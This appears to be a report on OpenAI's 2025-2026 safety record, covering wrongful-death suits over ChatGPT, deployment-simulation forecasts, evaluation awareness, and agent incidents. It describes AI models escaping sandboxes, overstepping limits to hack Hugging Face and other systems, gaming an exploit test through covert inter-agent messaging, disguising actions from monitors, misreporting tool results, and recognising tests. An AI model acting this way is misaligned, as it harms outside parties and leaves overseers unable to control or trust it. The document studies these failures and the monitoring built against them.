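OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain GPT-5. It estimated that, compared with the version released that August, the new one gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 answers in difficult cases and found 39% to 52% fewer bad answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The raters agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the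 time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

These percentages measure the model's answers, and nobody followed up with the people who received those answers. OpenAI also did not say how common bad answers had been in ordinary use. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning had been getting a bad answer each week, a 65% cut would reduce their number from 120,000 to 42,000.

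OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI explained that it had built the new tests around cases its models handled poorly, so the scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. Experience with one system therefore changed how OpenAI would check the next, as iterative deployment requires, though the change came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

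### Lawsuits over deaths

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his misuse of it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The public cannot read the full chat logs to check either account.

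Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it, months before the sycophantic update. After his parents sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though Thubron reports that the company relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, filed a suit that Fortune (2025) described as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

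Two of the suits filed in October 2026 concern deaths that occurred after OpenAI improved its handling of distress. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug over about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a New York Times review of her chats, which found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

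OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was old and had since been withdrawn, and that newer models recognise urgent situations better. This is the standard defence of iterative deployment, but improvements in a new model do not protect people still using the old one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died and more than nine months after it rolled back the sycophantic update. By October 2025 OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but if her parents' account is right, that safeguard did not protect Wan.

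The other suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that ChatGPT had information showing his age and that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. They say nobody alerted them. If this is true, the protections OpenAI introduced for minors after the Raine suit either failed or did not go far enough.

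The Raine and Wan families both cite OpenAI's copyright restrictions in their lawsuits. The Raines argue that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Wan's parents want a similar hard limit on advice about prescription drugs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* also gives OpenAI's figure that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A firm block would keep some of them from getting dangerous advice and others from getting useful information, and the lawsuits can't show which group is larger.

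Most of this litigation is at an early stage. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The court did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August.

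States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe.

In late November OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The courts could find OpenAI not liable on such grounds without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

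### Why some harms surface late

OpenAI recognised the sycophantic update as a mistake within three days. The Raines sued about four months after their son's death, the Habibs almost six months after their son's, and Wan's parents more than eight months after their daughter's. Relatives and reporters may find out about a harm before anyone sues, but the difference is still large.

People could notice the flattery in a single conversation, and many were having such conversations at once. The harms alleged in the lawsuits developed privately over weeks or months. The person affected may have thought the model was helping, and in the worst cases could no longer report a problem. Someone else then had to find the conversations and work out what they meant.

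Small trials can miss both rare failures and small increases in existing problems. If 0.07% of users already show signs of psychosis or mania and a new model raises that share by a tenth, a trial with 100,000 people on each model would find about 70 people with signs on the old model and 77 on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI would need about 1.2 million people in each group for even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Large-scale use could reveal such a rise if OpenAI counts the right things.

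OpenAI had access to many of these conversations all along but published its estimates only in October 2025. Outsiders had noticed the problem by July, when Georgetown Law published a *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy, prompted by the journalist Kashmir Hill's article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". The study of the r/ChatGPT forum found a rise in posts about emotional attachment that was detectable by October 2024. So part of the delay came from not looking, and better monitoring could shorten it.

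### Slower release and unnoticed harm

Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released its models more slowly, because it never withheld GPT-4o from one group while giving it to a similar group. If it had first given the April update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users, those 5 million people would probably have complained about the flattery too, and the other 99% would have been spared it. But a few more weeks of limited release might not have revealed a harm that takes months to develop.

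The same gap makes individual deaths hard to interpret. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them will die whatever ChatGPT tells them. A death after a harmful conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it, though the conversation may have contributed even if the person was already suicidal. The lawsuits are also one-sided evidence of ChatGPT's overall effect, because users it persuaded to see a doctor have no reason to sue.

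OpenAI could answer some of these questions by giving a safety update to a random group of users first and comparing them with other users before releasing it to everyone. Its October figures compare traffic before and after the changes, so a shift in who was using ChatGPT, or what they were using it for, could account for part of the improvement.

Unnoticed harms are even harder to study. In 2022 OpenAI asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect. Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many cases are being missed. Suppose clinicians reading a sample of conversations find 40 serious cases, an automated search of the same sample finds 50, and 10 cases are on both lists. The automated search has found a quarter of the clinicians' cases. If it also found a quarter of all cases, the sample contains about 200, of which about 120 are on neither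 list. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same people, such as those who never tell ChatGPT how they are feeling.

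## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and users found it within days. In January 2026, OpenAI researcher Hannah Sheahan claimed more generally that some failures, which she called "unknown unknowns", arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use (Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*).

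The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and behaviour in use an "evaluation gap". It cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Such cases show that a gap exists. Measuring its size requires forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and comparing the forecast with the rate after release, which OpenAI has now done.

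### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
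3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model counts the known kinds. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in about 18 of every 100,000 answers. When GPT-5.4 answered the same sort of conversations in a replay, the rate was 25, and after release it was 39. The replay correctly predicted an increase, but the rate after release was about 1.6 times the forecast.

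The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content and nine involved misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, the API and conversations with attached files. It had no separate category for flattery of the kind GPT-4o showed.

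### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates of model behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with the tests OpenAI already used for launch decisions, which consist of conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the older tests predicted 7, about as many as guessing would. With smaller changes included, replay predicted 20 of 27 and the older tests 16.

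Replay did less well against the much cruder method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, because many of the rates barely changed. Where the rates changed a lot, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't be sure before release which categories will have them.

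The team registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. It registered the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts beat the older tests in 7 of 9 categories, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did better, though their advantage shrank when the team corrected a mistake that had made the older tests look worse than they were. Nobody could have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but 12 out of 13 is still weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI can forecast before a release.

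Some of the individual results for GPT-5.4 were very good and some were very bad.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
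| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best, since OpenAI could have known before launch that lies about tools would triple. The worst miss, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. The miss on emotional reliance was smaller but arguably matters more, because OpenAI had already been slow to notice that harm once, and this time the replay pointed to a slight fall before the rate rose two and a half times.

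Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real service. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, so a change in what users asked could not be the main cause. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers could reduce these errors by improving the copy. But for a typical category, the rate in real use varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its models' instructions after launch.

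The study provides less evidence about unknown failures, which Sheahan's claim is about. The team knows of only one new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during these releases, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and its audit would have found it beforehand. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

### Replaying the work of agents

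An agent that edits files and sends requests over a network is harder to replay. Developers often can't rebuild the systems it worked on, and running an unreleased model on the live ones could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. It gives this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

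The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. A judging model was given a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in the model's system card. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the last step of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

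Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The counts are small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Neither model received a flag at level 4, though Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. The system card came out with the model, so these results were still forecasts, and OpenAI describes them as a guide to internal use more than external use.

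Other tests in the card gave more flattering comparisons.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a planted, off-limits target during very hard cybersecurity problems | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful outcomes in artificial workplace tasks, with the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Level 3 flags in replayed Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

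The improvement is smallest in the test that most resembles real work, though this may be a coincidence because the tests measure different behaviours. OpenAI built the first test after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It did not train Astra on that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Still, someone who saw only the first row would expect far too much improvement in real work.

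The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than Sol's. OpenAI judged the replayed tasks by reading that reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A second reason to doubt clean results is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model does something dangerous 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. The developer will measure a rate of 5% if the model recognises half of its tests, but only 0.1% if it recognises 99%. The model would seem fifty times safer in the second case, though it would be just as dangerous to users.

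In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this kind of awareness had grown during the training of OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, trace it to a stage of training that rewarded ability, before any safety training. In an experimental version of o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stage. OpenAI had not trained it on tests like these. The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not simply repeating a learned phrase everywhere.

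Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", their word for any reasoning about graders or overseers that the task does not mention. It increased on both kinds of test. They suspect that such reasoning helps a model earn reward in many settings. If so, heavy training by reward will tend to keep producing it.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. The early o3 often misbehaved while reasoning about how someone would grade it. A model may also misbehave because it thinks the setting is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity problems, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the result is less alarming. But models from other developers have mistaken real systems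 for simulations before going out of bounds.

Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its reasoning, which misses anything the model does not write down. In one test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the experimental version to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing the other reasons down. Asking the model is not a full solution either because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, its answer does not reveal what it had recognised during the task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models, and in all of them a simple statistical test could use that activity to partly separate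 test prompts from real ones.

Models can often tell tests from real conversations when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of both. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release and found that it wrote about being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. In a made-up research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time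 to test it.

### Whether replay avoids the problem

Replayed conversations come from real users, so they should contain few signs that they are tests. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in every group of ordinary tests. Metagaming appeared in roughly one in a thousand conversations in both the replays and real use, but in 62% of the tests for scheming.

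This was the easiest case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads earlier answers by an older one. Li and colleagues found that conversations keep a trace of the model that wrote them, which affects how test-like they seem to other models. The trace remained even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages. The trace differed mostly between companies' models, so it may matter little when OpenAI replays conversations from its own models.

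The results for agents are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI points out that several models had produced the original work, which makes the last figure a poor comparison. It puts more weight on its realism check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra may detect signs of simulation that Sol misses. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could.

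Replay seems to remove most of the problem in chat but only part of it in work with tools, where a model has many more chances to detect that it is being tested.

### Failures that replay cannot reach

Replaying conversations from an earlier release can give a developer a useful estimate, before the next release, of failures that graders already recognise and that happen at least a few times in 100,000 answers. Because the method needs those earlier conversations, it gives some support to iterative deployment. It works best with recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private data, so for now they have to use the less accurate public version or trust the company's own figures.

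Tests before release mostly can't detect rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. Researchers can find more rare failures by testing conversations where they expect them. If a failure occurs only when an agent deletes files, and 1% of tasks involve that, replaying only those tasks makes the failure a hundred times more common in the sample. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests more general ways of searching for rare behaviour. But a developer still has to know which behaviour to look for, or at least which situations might produce it.

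Even common failures are hard to predict on new kinds of task, because old conversations don't include the longer and riskier work that people will give a better model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The forecasts are therefore more reliable when each model is a small step from the last, as OpenAI expects, than when people use a model in a new way. Each replay also covers only a single answer, so it can't show how a user comes to depend on a chatbot over several months. Simulating more turns brought no clear gain, but the researchers were predicting faults in individual answers.

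Testing a new model by replaying old conversations is least effective when the model behaves well until misbehaviour would achieve something, which is the possibility that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Old conversations with a less capable model will contain few situations in which misbehaviour would achieve anything.

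## Failures in internal use, testing and training

Some of OpenAI's models caused the company's most serious known failures in 2026. These models had powerful tools, ran for long periods without supervision and had something to gain by breaking the rules. None of the failures came to light through public use. Staff were using one of the models internally, and OpenAI was testing or training others.

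### The long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff used the model on a limited scale, under monitoring.

In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when their sandbox blocked the upload. This one kept trying for an hour and got out of the sandbox.

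OpenAI quickly closed the upload, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The upload did little harm because the model had only published a useful training technique. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a password or a weapon design.

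In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user so. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been bad at, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards and restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

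OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode fits the doctrine fairly well, since people noticed failures that tests had missed, the harm was small, and OpenAI used the lessons to change both the model and its safeguards. The evidence that the fix worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no date for the pause and no count of the bad actions that the new monitor caught or missed. It judged all the misses low in severity, though one was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run.

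OpenAI published this account on 20 July. On the same day its investigators connected its models to an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in which agents were supposed to work separately, mostly without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared internal service, asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the service into an unauthorised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet.

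An OpenAI team saw signs of both problems in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps they knew of and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. They treated the incident as a security fault, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

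The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

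An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym problem, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the report's other main figures are more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents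 taking part in the attack.

The agents had read about the public version of the test and believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents that already had their answers gained nothing from those days of attacking Hugging Face.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But their restraint could be fragile. One agent hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and carried on.

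### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually took full control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert about that activity started an investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

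OpenAI therefore recognised the attack nine days after it started and 69 days after the first note on the message board. It found the attack on Hugging Face by investigating an attack on itself, and might have taken much longer if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

A milder form of the failure came first, and somebody noticed it, but OpenAI did not recognise it as a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating.

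OpenAI could have seen more at the time if it had run its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning, on these tests. It already ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. It also ran the tests without protections that its customers get. In a later experiment, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

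OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to learn what its models could do and decide what protection they would need after release. The test was meant to help prevent harm to the public, but it harmed another company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

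The independent evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the weeks when staff first saw signs of trouble. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a transcript is not always a reliable record of what an agent did.

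METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need the models, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and a way to search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

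### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model gained access to a Medicare portal. OpenAI didn't learn of the access until August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. If OpenAI had caught and understood the case in June, it would have had another warning before July.

OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour by its agents. California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

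The review is to OpenAI's credit, because the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by looking for other failures. It also suggests that OpenAI's routine monitoring had missed a good deal. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of how serious each case was, and the lawsuit's figure is an allegation.

### The August and September pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps, which were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI later wrote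 that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI used the time to tighten security and extend its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff to a problem within 30 minutes of detecting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

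Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it may overstate the system's performance, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

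A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training got past its network controls, reached the internet and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

| Failure | Began | OpenAI recognised it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised message board | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
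| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Internet access during training | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

The improvement is large. But OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening its research systems, and a model still found a way out.

OpenAI then stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported those in widely used open-source software to its maintainers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially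 exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without live internet access, and announced this on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

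### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

After OpenAI determined in August that Astra might be Critical, it kept much of its work on the model paused until it could move that work to more secure systems. On 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical level, it began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

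The restrictions follow the approach OpenAI set out in 2025 for models too risky for general release. OpenAI had expected to revise its written rules, the Preparedness Framework, before Astra became Critical, but it did not. In August it promised to extend the framework across training and deployment, but it seems not to have published a revised version by early December.

Accounts also conflict over who was applying the policy. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

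At the end of September OpenAI dropped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the interview and thinks it is good news on the whole that OpenAI cancelled the release and said so openly.

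This decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety. Eighteen months earlier, it had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But the cancellation was partly a commercial decision, since Altman said that the model would not have been good for users and described cancelling it as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI also learned of the faults through internal testing, before the public had used the model. It hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, and published the GPT-6.2 system card about seven weeks after the cancellation.

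### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documents during training. Ideally, these would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

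A developer might claim, for example, that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with narrower claims, perhaps that the training does not reward rule-breaking, that the sandbox will contain the model, and that monitors will catch an escape in time. Each of these claims needs evidence. OpenAI's guidelines likewise cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

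卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how the process should work:

1. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
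4. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new finding could undermine the safety case, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.
6. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause, notifies any third parties affected as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

The fifth step addresses the mistake OpenAI made before July. A safety case for the May training runs would have required OpenAI to argue that the agents could not communicate with one another. The message board would then have been evidence against a written claim, giving OpenAI a reason to stop before it knew how serious the problem was. The team that saw the board would still have needed to know about the claim and report what it saw.

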